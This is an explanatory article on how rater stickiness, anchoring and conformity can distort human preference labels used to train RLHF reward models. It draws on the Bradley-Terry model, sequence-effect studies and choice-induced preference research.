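# Correcting human preference data for rater stickiness, anchoring and conformity before reward modeling

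## How do human judgments become a reward model, and where can a rater's history enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts an AI system using people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where no program can check an answer. For example, nobody has a test for whether a story is engaging, but most people can say which of two stories they prefer. A person who makes such choices is a rater, and each recorded choice between two responses to the same prompt is a preference label. Developers train a reward model on these labels to score any response. They then adjust the original system until its responses earn high scores, and the result is the fine-tuned model.

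OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes its training in three steps. First, people wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, hired raters ranked the system's responses to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on those rankings. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm changed the system's behavior to raise its scores from the reward model, with a penalty for straying too far from the version that imitated people. The raters therefore influenced this last step only through their rankings.

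### From choices to scores

The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a rater picks A over B at

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A - r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give response A a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 0.4 gives it 60%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. A good mood that lifts a rater's opinion of both responses equally therefore cancels out of a comparison, as does severity, a rater's stable tendency to score lower than other raters do. Neither cancels when the rater scores one response alone.

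To train the reward model, developers minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the labels. For one label it is

-log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected).

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. It is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 if the rejected response leads by 2. Labels that the model gave a low probability change the scores most, so a wrong label on a clear-cut pair affects the model more than a wrong label on a close pair. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number instead of the next word.

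*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) tested whether reward model scores behave like real probabilities. On the paper's helpfulness data, the model's accuracy at each score gap closely followed the sigmoid curve. This suggests that the model fit the labels well, but it doesn't test the raters' judgments. A reward model that predicts labels perfectly will also reproduce any distortion in them. Developers want to measure latent quality, the unobserved value that a rater's judgment should reflect.

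### The rater equation

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, spell out the assumption behind standard practice: each label is a random draw from the true preference probability for that pair. What the rater did five minutes ago plays no part. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture, objects that preferences drift during labeling and depend on context and framing. One way to make room for this is to add terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

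logit P(choose A) = (r_A - r_B) + rater's habit + a(previous label on another item) + k(own earlier choice on this item) + m(visible peer verdict).

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and it is the inverse of the sigmoid. With only the first term on the right, the equation reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. A label for A counts as +1, a label for B as -1, and a split vote as the average of its labels. A term with nothing to refer to is 0. The weights a, k and m measure three distortions.

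- **Anchoring** (a) is the influence of earlier items, or of the labels given to them, on the judgment of a different item. A positive a means assimilation, a pull toward the previous judgment; a negative a means contrast, a push away from it.
- **Stickiness** (k) is a rater's tendency to keep a preference already stated about the same item when a fresh judgment would differ.
- **Conformity** (m) is a shift of a rater's label toward labels by others that the rater can see.

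Suppose A is slightly better, with a quality gap of 0.4 and every other term at zero. A rater picks A 60% of the time. Now show the rater a unanimous vote for B, and let m be 1. The right-hand side becomes 0.4 - 1 = -0.6, and A's chance drops to 35%. A reward model that fitted such labels exactly would put B ahead by 0.6. (The value of m is an illustration, not a measurement.)

The form of the equation comes from research on perception. In *Adaptive biasing of action-selective cortical build-up activity by stimulus history*, people judged whether moving dots drifted up or down, and the researchers modeled each choice with the current stimulus, an overall bias and a weighted sum of previous choices and stimuli. *Adaptive History Biases Result from Confidence-Weighted Accumulation of past Choices* uses the same approach. *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox*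 reports a coefficient of 0.25 for the previous choice, positive for 31 of 34 people. If a were 0.25 in the rater equation, an even choice would become 56 to 44. The same people repeated their previous choice only 50.6% of the time, which is no different from chance, so a simple count of repetitions would have missed the effect. Because these studies all concern perceptual judgments, they don't support any particular value of a for people who judge AI responses.

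The anchoring term *a* has a less natural meaning for preference labels than for ratings. In a series of ratings, it would capture a pull toward or away from the last score. In a series of pairs, it captures a pull toward or away from the side the rater just chose, because response A on one pair and response A on the next share only their place on the screen.

Left-right position bias belongs to the habit term because it is a constant lean toward one side, regardless of what came before. The equivalent in sports statistics is home-field advantage, which *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) lists among the known extensions of Bradley-Terry. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. This gap may not be bias, since the second response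 also got the higher helpfulness score more often, and stronger models may have supplied it more often. Assigning responses to sides at random would settle whether the gap comes from position or quality.

Honest disagreement belongs to the first term, since two careful raters can see different quality gaps in the same pair, and it is common. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its own authors agreed only about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, even though they shared an understanding of the task. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured agreement in two datasets using weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, and found 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. A correction that treated every minority label as a distortion would discard many real opinions.

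### What each way of collecting labels lets in

A rater's history has the fewest ways to affect the labels when raters judge single pairs and cannot see each other's work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 pairs judged this way. Three to five independent raters scored each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better. Because raters saw no peer labels and had made no earlier choice on the same pair, the k and m terms are zero, but raters could still anchor to the previous pair.

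Scoring responses before comparing them can let a rater's earlier answers influence the stated preference. For HelpSteer2-Preference, raters first scored each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including helpfulness, and only then said which response they preferred. A rater who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 3 has largely indicated a preference already. The final preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Both sound, stable judgment and a wish to look consistent would produce that correlation, and the data are not enough to tell them apart.

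Scale ratings of single responses are the format most open to anchoring, because the rater has no rival response to compare against and may use the last one they scored as a reference point. These ratings also depend on how severe each rater is. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected ratings from up to five people per response and kept the three that agreed most.

Ranking several responses at once saves time, but the resulting pairs are highly correlated. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. Each response appears in several pairs, so a rater who misjudges one response because of the one read just before it can get up to eight labels wrong.

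In a multi-turn conversation, a rater's earlier choices shape the text they judge next. In Anthropic's interface, the rater chose one of two responses at each turn and the conversation continued from the chosen one, for about four comparisons per conversation. Each turn is a new item, so any influence from the previous turn counts as anchoring, though it may feel to the rater more like loyalty to an earlier choice. The reward model was slightly more accurate on the first turn and about equally accurate on all later ones. This pattern is hard to interpret because the reward model also receives the earlier turns and could learn to predict their influence on the rater. Lambert mentions a related open question, whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the responses.

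Repeated items are included to check raters, and stickiness matters most on these items. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged 75 pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 68% of the time: 73.9% when they had first called it much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. These numbers are rough because there were only ten raters, but they suggest that many slight preferences barely last beyond the session. Raters could still remember their earlier choices even though those choices were hidden.

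Liu and colleagues propose giving raters some pairs twice as a quality check and treating self-agreement as a sign of care. Stickiness would undermine this check. For the earlier pair with a gap of 0.4, two fresh, independent judgments agree 52% of the time. If k is 1, agreement rises to 74%, while the share of second judgments for A rises only from 60% to 62%. The rater looks far more reliable, but the second judgment gives the developer almost no new information. A stable personal taste would also raise agreement, which is one reason k is hard to estimate. Swapping the sides on the repeat would expose a rater who always picks the left side, because that rater's choice would move to the other response, but it would not expose one who remembers the earlier answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) swapped the sides on repeats after a long delay, though its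 raters judged how similar two responses were rather than which they preferred.

Conformity can enter when an expert reviews a rater's label. Liu and colleagues' analysis of expert checks assumes that the two labels are independent for a given pair. An expert who sees the rater's label before judging breaks that assumption, and their agreement then overstates how good the label was. Public votes are a more extreme case. The Stanford Human Preferences data, which *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses, prefers whichever of two Reddit answers won more upvotes, and Reddit often shows voters the running score. A weaker channel is the shared chat room where OpenAI answered InstructGPT raters' questions. One rater's doubt about a case could reach the others there, though nothing suggests that it swayed their labels.

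Outsiders can seldom tell which of these entry points matter in practice. According to Lambert, the effect of small interface changes is not well studied, and as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Random error is the milder problem. Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as someone who flips a coin on some share of pairs. If that share is one in five, A's 60% becomes 58%. The measured gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.32, but A still leads, and enough labels will reveal it. In the conformity example, A is at 35%, and collecting more labels the same way would only make that estimate more precise.

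*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) draws the same distinction for raters under stress. The paper presents a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, but the arithmetic applies to any directional error. If a fifth of the labels come from raters whose choices have shifted by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves from 50% to 53% and the reward gap by about 0.12. Errors that raters share also reduce the information in a dataset. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured that correlation among people who label AI responses.

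Whether anchoring causes random or systematic error depends on the design. If each rater sees the pairs in a different random order, the previous label favors A about as often as B, and the effect mostly averages out across raters. If all raters see the same order, each pair follows the same predecessor for everyone, and the error becomes systematic. With stickiness, raters repeat their first mistake in later labels, so asking the same person again does little to remove it. Conformity is the most worrying because one visible verdict pushes everyone who sees it in the same direction.

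Common cleaning methods are built for random error. Wang and colleagues raised weighted kappa in HelpSteer2-Preference from 0.489 to 0.843 by keeping the three most similar labels for each pair and dropping pairs with wide disagreement. This works well against one rater's mistake. It could do harm when an influence is shared by several raters, because the influence creates agreement and the filter would then discard the one rater who resisted it. The HelpSteer raters worked independently, so this concern applies to using the method on other data. Detecting the problem afterwards would require records that most datasets lack. Timestamps are often available and rater identities sometimes are, but estimating a also requires knowing what a rater had seen beforehand, which, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, usually goes unrecorded.

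## Does one judgment change the next?

In a 1968 example, the psychologist Allen Parducci described people rating how evil acts were from 1 to 10. They rated poisoning a neighbor's barking dog as more evil just after judging the theft of a hotel towel than just after judging the use of guns on striking workers. Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019), in *Decision contamination in the wild*, retell this as a case of contrast, in which the poisoning seems worse when compared with a petty theft.

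Vinson and colleagues also mention that nobody's opinion of the poisoner may have changed. People who had just given the shooting a very high number may have rated the dog's poisoning lower only to leave room on the scale. If so, the effect might not carry over to preference labels, where a rater picks one of two responses and doesn't use a scale. But they point to a 2009 experiment by Olivola and Sagara in which people only chose between a risky option and a safer one, and the death tolls they had seen beforehand still shifted their choices.

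### Three explanations and two signs

In assimilation, people start from their last score and adjust it too little for the new item if they mostly notice what the two items share. High scores then tend to follow high scores, so consecutive scores are positively correlated. A contrast effect makes the correlation negative, because a strong item raises the standard people apply to the next one.

The gambler's fallacy also produces a negative correlation. People expect even a short sequence to resemble the long-run mix, so after several acceptances they expect a rejection before reading the next item. A negative correlation could therefore come from either contrast or the gambler's fallacy. The two are distinguishable in principle because contrast depends on the previous item's quality, while the gambler's fallacy depends on its label.

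Labels can also be correlated even when one judgment doesn't affect the next. A generous rater gives many high scores in a row, which looks like assimilation, and a tired rater may keep pressing the same button. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people through several batches of texts. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, although one of the three showed only a weak trend. In a simple random sequence, this increase would mean that the chance of repeating the last label rose from roughly 31% to 44%.

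Subtracting each person's own average to remove differences in generosity can mislead in the other direction. If someone gave six labels and one was above that average, the other five must on average be below it, which creates a correlation of about -0.2 even if no label affected another. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, warn about both errors. They control for each person's leniency using all of that person's decisions except the current one.

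### Crowdsourced labels with a known answer

The most useful study for AI data is Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, because it covers several labeling tasks with one method. For each label, they fitted

label now = b0 + b1 × (same rater's previous label) + b2 × (expert label) + noise.

If raters respond only to the current item, the expert label explains the pattern and b1 is zero. A positive b1 suggests assimilation, and a negative b1 suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

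Two of the tasks had yes-or-no answers. Raters decided whether one sentence followed from another, in batches of 20, or which of two events happened first, in batches of 10. Ten people labeled each batch, and the analysis controlled for how often each of them answered "true." Among raters who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, b1 was -0.169 for the sentence task and -0.567 for the event task. These values are on the logit scale, with labels coded 0 and 1. The rater equation codes labels as -1 and +1, so the matching values of a are half as large, about -0.08 and -0.28. For an evenly balanced item, the event-task value means a 57% chance of "true" after a "false" and 43% after a "true."

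The result depends on which raters the analysis includes. When it includes all raters in the event task, the paper's table gives b1 as +0.198, although the text describes it as slightly negative. The estimates for all raters are not statistically significant in either the event task or the sentence task. Mathur and colleagues suspect that raters who gave the same answer to every item were masking the effect, and the negative coefficients became significant once they removed those raters.

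In a third task, raters scored the emotions in 100 news headlines. For the better raters, b1 was -0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. Raters gave six other ratings between one score for an emotion and the next, which may have weakened the influence of the earlier score, though the dataset was also small.

The last task is the closest to scoring AI responses. Raters used a 100-point slider to judge how well machine translations from Spanish preserved the original meaning. At least 15 people scored each of the 12 batches of 100 sentence pairs. The researchers standardized each rater's scores separately. The coefficient b1 was positive for all three groups, at 0.030 for good raters, 0.037 for moderate ones and 0.192 for those whose work had failed the quality checks. A good rater's score therefore rose by only 3% of any increase in the previous score.

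The effect also shrank as good raters gained practice. It was 0.044 in the first third of a batch, 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. For moderate raters, it fell from 0.063 to 0.014. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people were learning to use the slider at the start. The rejected raters didn't improve, and their coefficient was highest in the last third, at 0.225. Quality checks that remove careless raters should therefore remove much of the assimilation, at least in this kind of task.

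### Why 15 raters did not cancel the effect

Even a small effect of the previous item can remain after averaging several raters' scores. Mathur and colleagues grouped translations by the score of the one just before. With one rater per translation, those that followed a high-scoring translation scored 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging 5 raters reduced the gap to 0.14, and averaging 15 reduced it only to 0.12.

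Averaging does not remove the pull because everyone who scored a batch saw the sentences in the same order, which made the pull a systematic error. Suppose sentence 40 follows an excellent translation, and each rater scores it 0.06 too high as a result. Each score then contains the true quality, the extra 0.06 and some noise particular to that rater. Averaging 15 scores cuts the noise to about a quarter of its size but does not reduce the 0.06.

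But the 0.12 gap is not a clean measure of this shared error. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds average about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a coefficient of 0.03 predicts a gap of only about 0.07. Part of the mismatch probably arises because the translation data had no expert scores. The regression controlled for the crowd's average instead, which already includes any pull that all the raters shared. Good translations may also have followed other good ones slightly more often by chance in those 12 fixed orders, and the comparison of groups doesn't adjust for that.

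Comparisons between whole translation systems are fairly safe, because each system's sentences follow good and bad ones about equally often. Scores for single sentences are still biased, and Mathur and colleagues warn against using them to train automatic metrics. The same risk applies to reward models, because developers train them on labels for individual responses.

Agreement between raters won't reveal whether one judgment affects the next, because a shared bias also creates agreement, as *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control in data labeling, points out. If raters see the items in separate random orders, the effect lowers agreement instead. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), each person scored texts in a different order, and one noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts, which is contrast. Nobody else saw that run, so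 the effect would appear in the data as disagreement.

### Evidence from reviews and long sessions

Vinson and colleagues looked for the same patterns outside the laboratory, in 2.2 million Yelp reviews of businesses and more than 4 million Amazon reviews of films and television. They measured how far each star rating was from the reviewer's average, then tested whether the reviewer's previous rating predicted that distance. On both sites, each extra star on the previous review was associated with a rating about 0.16 stars lower on the current one. This association was about half as large for the review before that, and close to zero seven reviews back. Even the previous review explained at most about 3% of the variation.

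The study can't establish that this apparent contrast is real, because people choose what they review. Vinson and colleagues concede that someone who has just had a terrible meal may pick the next restaurant more carefully. The reviewer's average also seems to include the previous rating. For a person with ten other reviews, one extra star on the previous one raises the average by 0.1 and so lowers the current rating relative to it by 0.1, even if the reviewer's judgment hasn't changed. This artifact is smaller for people with long histories, and only they have a review seven places back, so it could also explain some of the fading. In the paper's favor, the slope vanished when the researchers shuffled the order of the reviews. The size of the effect is still too uncertain to apply to people rating AI responses, who don't choose their items and judge them minutes apart.

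Other studies test the effect of position in a session instead of the effect of the previous label. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analyzed 44,550 judgments of whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. The 908 participants each labeled up to 50 tweets in one of five versions of the interface. From the first tweet to the fiftieth, the chance of a hate-speech label fell by 2.8 percentage points and the chance of an offensive-language label by 4.5 points. Because tweets were randomly assigned to positions, both should have stayed constant if order had no effect.

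Beck and colleagues consider fatigue or boredom the most likely cause of the decline. Contrast could also produce it, if a stream of nasty tweets made later ones seem mild. Beck and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, because all 15 people who labeled a batch saw the tweets in the same order. The decline was statistically significant in only five of the ten combinations of interface and label. It was also no larger than the five- to seven-point change in labeling rates that the team had found earlier when it split the two questions across two screens.

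Position effects vary with the task. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports that later items usually rank better when people evaluate a sequence. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), where people rated responses as text or as audio, ratings didn't drift over the session, even though people worked faster as it went on. A steady average doesn't rule out anchoring, because good and bad preceding items, if equally common, can push individual ratings up and down without moving the mean.

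The most direct way to test for anchoring is to control what people see first. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler had people score product reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Some participants began with the most negative reviews and others with the most positive. Across 17 experiments with 1,640 people, the opening reviews affected how accurately participants scored the later ones. Because the researchers chose the opening reviews, differences in reviewers' habits or choices can't explain this result. They measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so the result could reflect either contrast or assimilation.

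### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen and colleagues found negative correlations between consecutive decisions among professionals, so the problem is not limited to inattentive crowdworkers. Their largest effects came from loan officers in India, who reviewed real past applications in an experiment. When officers earned the same for approving a bad loan as for approving a good one, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application right after approving another. Among officers who approved a moderate share of loans, the drop was about 23 points. When pay depended on accuracy, the effect in the full group was close to zero.

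In the loan experiment, even a perfectly accurate officer's decisions would have shown a negative correlation, because each session had four good loans and two bad ones, so the remaining files were worse on average after a good loan. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) address this problem in slides on an earlier version of the work. The officers didn't know about the fixed mix, and the effect remained at 7 points after controlling for the quality of the current loan. Officers who had guessed the mix should also have relied on it more when accuracy paid, but the opposite happened. AI labeling could have the same problem if each batch contains a set number of deliberately bad responses as a quality check.

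Overall, US asylum judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case. The figure rose to 3.3 points for similar cases heard on the same day by judges who neither granted nor refused nearly everything. Baseball umpires were about 1.5 points less likely to call a strike if they had called one on the previous pitch, even among pitches in exactly the same place. The figure was 3.5 points for pitches near the edge of the strike zone and 0.2 points for obvious pitches.

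The umpire result suggests that a rater's expectation about what should come next affects close pairs more than clear-cut ones, because close pairs leave more room for doubt. More time per item may reduce this effect, since loan officers who spent longer on a file showed less of it.

Chen and colleagues also tried to separate the gambler's fallacy from contrast. If contrast were responsible, an excellent previous case should hurt the next one more than a case that barely passed, even though both got a yes. They found no such pattern for judges or loan officers, which favors the gambler's fallacy. They don't rule out contrast, because their measures of the previous case's quality were imperfect.

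AI systems that judge items in sequence can show a similar negative pattern. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026), three commercial models each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance. Up to about half of that gap arises because rejecting a weak proposal leaves a slightly better set to judge. The effect was still negative for all three models after Li and Ding accounted for the quality of each proposal. These results don't show whether human raters behave the same way.

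### What carries over to pairs of AI responses

No published study appears to have tested whether a human rater's choice on one pair of AI responses changes the choice on the next pair, or whether contrast or assimilation occurs when raters rank several responses to one prompt. Such effects could occur between pairs when raters judge several in a row. *Compare without Despair* (2024) had raters read a source text and then judge five consecutive pairs of its summaries. It randomized which summary came first in each pair to prevent position bias, but did not study influence between pairs.

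The closest evidence concerns the order of responses within a pair. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters leaned toward the second response by 5.1 points, and 3.7 of those points came from pairs where the winner was only "slightly better." Wang and colleagues suggest that the response a rater read last may leave a stronger impression. That explanation would fit the pattern among umpires, where effects were larger on close calls, though a difference in quality between the first and second responses could still explain the lean.

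Without direct tests, the best guide is to ask which mechanisms still work when raters choose between two responses instead of scoring one. Contrast should have a much weaker effect, because if a brilliant pair makes both responses in the next pair look equally worse, the gap between them stays the same. A rater's mood cancels out in the same way. The gap does change if one response is lowered more than the other. For example, if the response read first loses 0.5 and the other loses only 0.2, the perceived quality gap shifts by 0.3.

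The gambler's fallacy carries over more easily, because it concerns the labels themselves. A rater who has picked the left response four times in a row may start to expect the right one to win. In the earlier pair, A leads by 0.4 and wins 60% of the time. Suppose the effect is -0.28, as in the event-order task, which also asked people to choose between two things. If every rater had just picked the side where A now appears, A's chance would fall to 53%, and a reward model fitted to those labels would estimate A's lead at 0.12. If each side was equally likely to have won the previous pair, A's average chance would be 59.7% instead of 59.9%, so the effect would almost disappear.

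Assimilation could affect labels that record how strong a preference is. In many datasets, raters mark on a scale whether a response is slightly better or much better. A rater who has just answered "much better" might choose it again too readily. The winner could stay the same while the recorded strength is wrong, which would matter to developers who train on both.

The evidence from ratings should apply most directly to rankings. All the responses answer the same prompt, but each has a different neighbor, so a shift caused by the neighbor doesn't cancel. If several responses are equally good but one looks 0.3 better because the rater read it right after a terrible answer, it would beat each of its equals about 57% of the time.

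## Do raters hold on to a preference once they have stated it?

Sometimes a rater judges the same pair of responses twice and prefers response A both times. The rater may have a stable opinion, in which case two fresh judgments would have agreed. The rater may remember the earlier answer and repeat it, perhaps to save effort or to look consistent. Or choosing A may have made the rater like A more, so the later judgment is sincere but partly caused by the earlier choice.

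A stable opinion is part of the quality gap in the rater equation, and developers want the reward model to learn it. Memory of an earlier answer and a strengthened preference both count as stickiness and raise k. Memory matters only if the rater sees the same pair again, while a strengthened preference for response A could also affect new comparisons, such as one between A and a third response to the same prompt.

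### The free-choice experiments

Psychologists have studied how choosing something strengthens the preference for it since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. People rate a set of items such as posters or music albums, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's goes down, and researchers call the widening gap "spread." The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. Someone who has turned down an attractive poster can reduce the discomfort by liking it less.

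Izuma and Murayama (2013) recount in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* that researchers later reported the pattern in people with amnesia, four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. The amnesia result seemed to rule out memory as the cause, since these patients' ratings shifted even though they had trouble remembering what they had chosen.

### Noisy ratings produce the same pattern

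Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, as long as ratings are noisy and choices partly reflect what people like.

Suppose a rater scores two AI responses 7 out of 10 but really likes one of them 1 point more, a difference that noise in the scores has hidden. Asked to choose, the rater picks the better-liked response 80% of the time. The rater then scores both again, with new noise but the same opinion, and the better-liked response leads by 1 point on average. The chosen response therefore leads by

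0.8 × 1 - 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points.

The two responses had equal initial scores, so a researcher would measure a spread of 0.6 even though the rater's opinion never changed. The choice revealed a preference that the original scores didn't show. Spread can therefore appear even when the rater doesn't remember the choice, so the amnesia result doesn't distinguish memory from a strengthened preference.

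The size of this artifact depends on how random people's choices are. If the rater in the example had chosen by flipping a coin, the expected spread would be zero. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes a defense of the older experiments on the grounds that the objection matters less the more random real choices are.

Chen and Risen found the same problem in an experiment that used only choices. If a child likes an apple, a banana and a cherry about equally and picks the apple over the banana, three of the six possible orders of preference remain. The banana beats the cherry in only one of those three, so the child should pick the banana over the cherry about one third of the time, even if the first choice changed nothing. The four-year-olds in the experiment picked the previously rejected item 37% of the time. The original researchers had compared this with 50% and concluded that the children's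 preferences had changed. Likewise, an AI response that has lost one comparison should lose the next one more often, even if the rater isn't sticky.

Chen and Risen measured the artifact directly by asking 80 people to rank 15 art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before ranking again, and the other half chose after both rankings. From the first ranking to the second, the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one among people who chose in between. It gained 1.75 places among people who chose afterwards, whose choice could not have affected their rankings. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

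Choosing may have had more effect when it had real consequences. In another experiment, 100 people knew they would receive the print they picked. The gains were 1.94 places when the choice came between the two rankings and 0.94 when it came after both. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's supporting theorem is incorrect as stated, though it can be recovered in a particular case. This doesn't make the older experiments valid, because people who chose last still showed spread.

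### What remains after removing the artifact

One way to avoid the artifact is to let people think they are choosing when they aren't. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment in which people believed they were picking between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen had shown only strings of nonsense letters. People still rated their supposed choice higher afterwards, but their ratings didn't change when a computer did the choosing. People's choices did not depend on their taste, so they could not have revealed an existing preference.

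Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments that had controlled for the artifact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier review of standard free-choice experiments had put it at 0.61. The best current estimate comes from *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), which pooled 43 artifact-free studies with 2,191 participants. It found an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that selective publication explained it. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences, though by less than psychologists once thought.

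The reason choosing changes preferences is less certain. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* tested a different classic experiment, in which people write essays against their own views, and its results cast doubt on whether that experiment is robust evidence for dissonance. Even if dissonance isn't the cause, choosing could still change preferences for another reason. For example, people may infer what they like from what they remember choosing.

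In a large experiment with real money, *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) found no effect of earlier choices on later ones. Participants first chose between a target lottery and another that the researchers had randomly made clearly better or clearly worse, so chance determined whether they picked or rejected the target. They then chose between the target and a new lottery. Those who had picked the target earlier were no more likely to pick it this time than those who had rejected it.

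This design is closer to preference labeling than the poster experiments are, because it measures a later choice instead of a rating. But the first choices were deliberately easy, and dissonance theory predicts a change mainly after hard ones. The result suggests that beating an obviously bad response won't give an AI response an unearned advantage in its next comparison, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the first choice is hard.

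People may also repeat a choice because they are still in the same state of mind. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) analyzed data from 30 people who each made 210 choices between pairs of snacks, with 60 pairs appearing twice. People were more likely to repeat their choice when the two appearances were closer together. Memory could explain this, but so could a craving for salt that lasts for several choices.

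The snack data fit well with a simple rule in which each choice raises the value of the chosen snack by about 18 cents and lowers the other's by the same amount, on a scale from $0 to $3. But Zylberberg and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model in which the considerations on a person's mind carry over from one moment to the next, so the rule's good fit doesn't prove that choosing changed anyone's taste. After reading a long-winded answer, a person rating AI responses might favor the shorter response both times a pair appears that afternoon, then favor the longer one the next day.

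Nobody appears to have published an artifact-free version of the free-choice experiment on AI responses. Raters don't take home the response they pick, so they may have less reason to justify their choices than Chen and Risen's participants did. The 0.40 estimate is evidence that k could be above zero when a rater sees the same pair again, but it can't be converted into a value of k.

### Raters who see the wrong choice attributed to them

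In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone misreports their choice. The method comes from research on choice blindness, in which people chose between photographs of faces and researchers then secretly swapped the pictures. Participants missed 87% of those swaps, and many explained in detail why they preferred a face they had rejected.

Wu recruited 50 people online, and each judged 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After half of the choices, Wu showed the rater a single response on a new page, said it was the one they had chosen, and asked them to explain why. Four times per person, Wu showed the rejected response instead. Raters objected in 18 of these 200 trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected.

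Those 18 objections came from 11 people. Wu's 95% confidence interval for the undetected share (86% to 94%) treats the 200 trials as independent, so it is probably somewhat too narrow.

The way Wu coded detection matters more, because a rater who noticed the swap, assumed the website had made a mistake and didn't mention it would count as having missed it. Two AI models read the explanations and counted a swap as detected only if the rater explicitly wrote that the displayed response was not the one they had selected. Criticizing the response did not count. Wu also used AI models to classify what each explanation was about and checked their classifications by hand.

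| What the rater's explanation did | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0% |
| Matched the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the rejected response on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
| Was too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 trials in the third row clearly show raters defending a choice they had not made. In one, the rater had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. Shown the other response instead, the rater called it specific and accurate and cited a detail that appeared only there. The 69 explanations that matched the original choice suggest that many raters remembered some of what they had liked, even though they didn't object. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

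Raters made their choices before the swap, and an ordinary labeling system would have stored those choices correctly, so the study doesn't show that any preference label was wrong. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but stay silent "produce the same corrupted training signal," but that would be true only if the system stored the false choice. This could happen if a software bug attached a label to the wrong response and the rater then approved it during a review. Wu's experiment suggests that such a review would catch few errors, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur. Wu's separate reward-model experiments don't show this either, because Wu flipped the labels on purpose.

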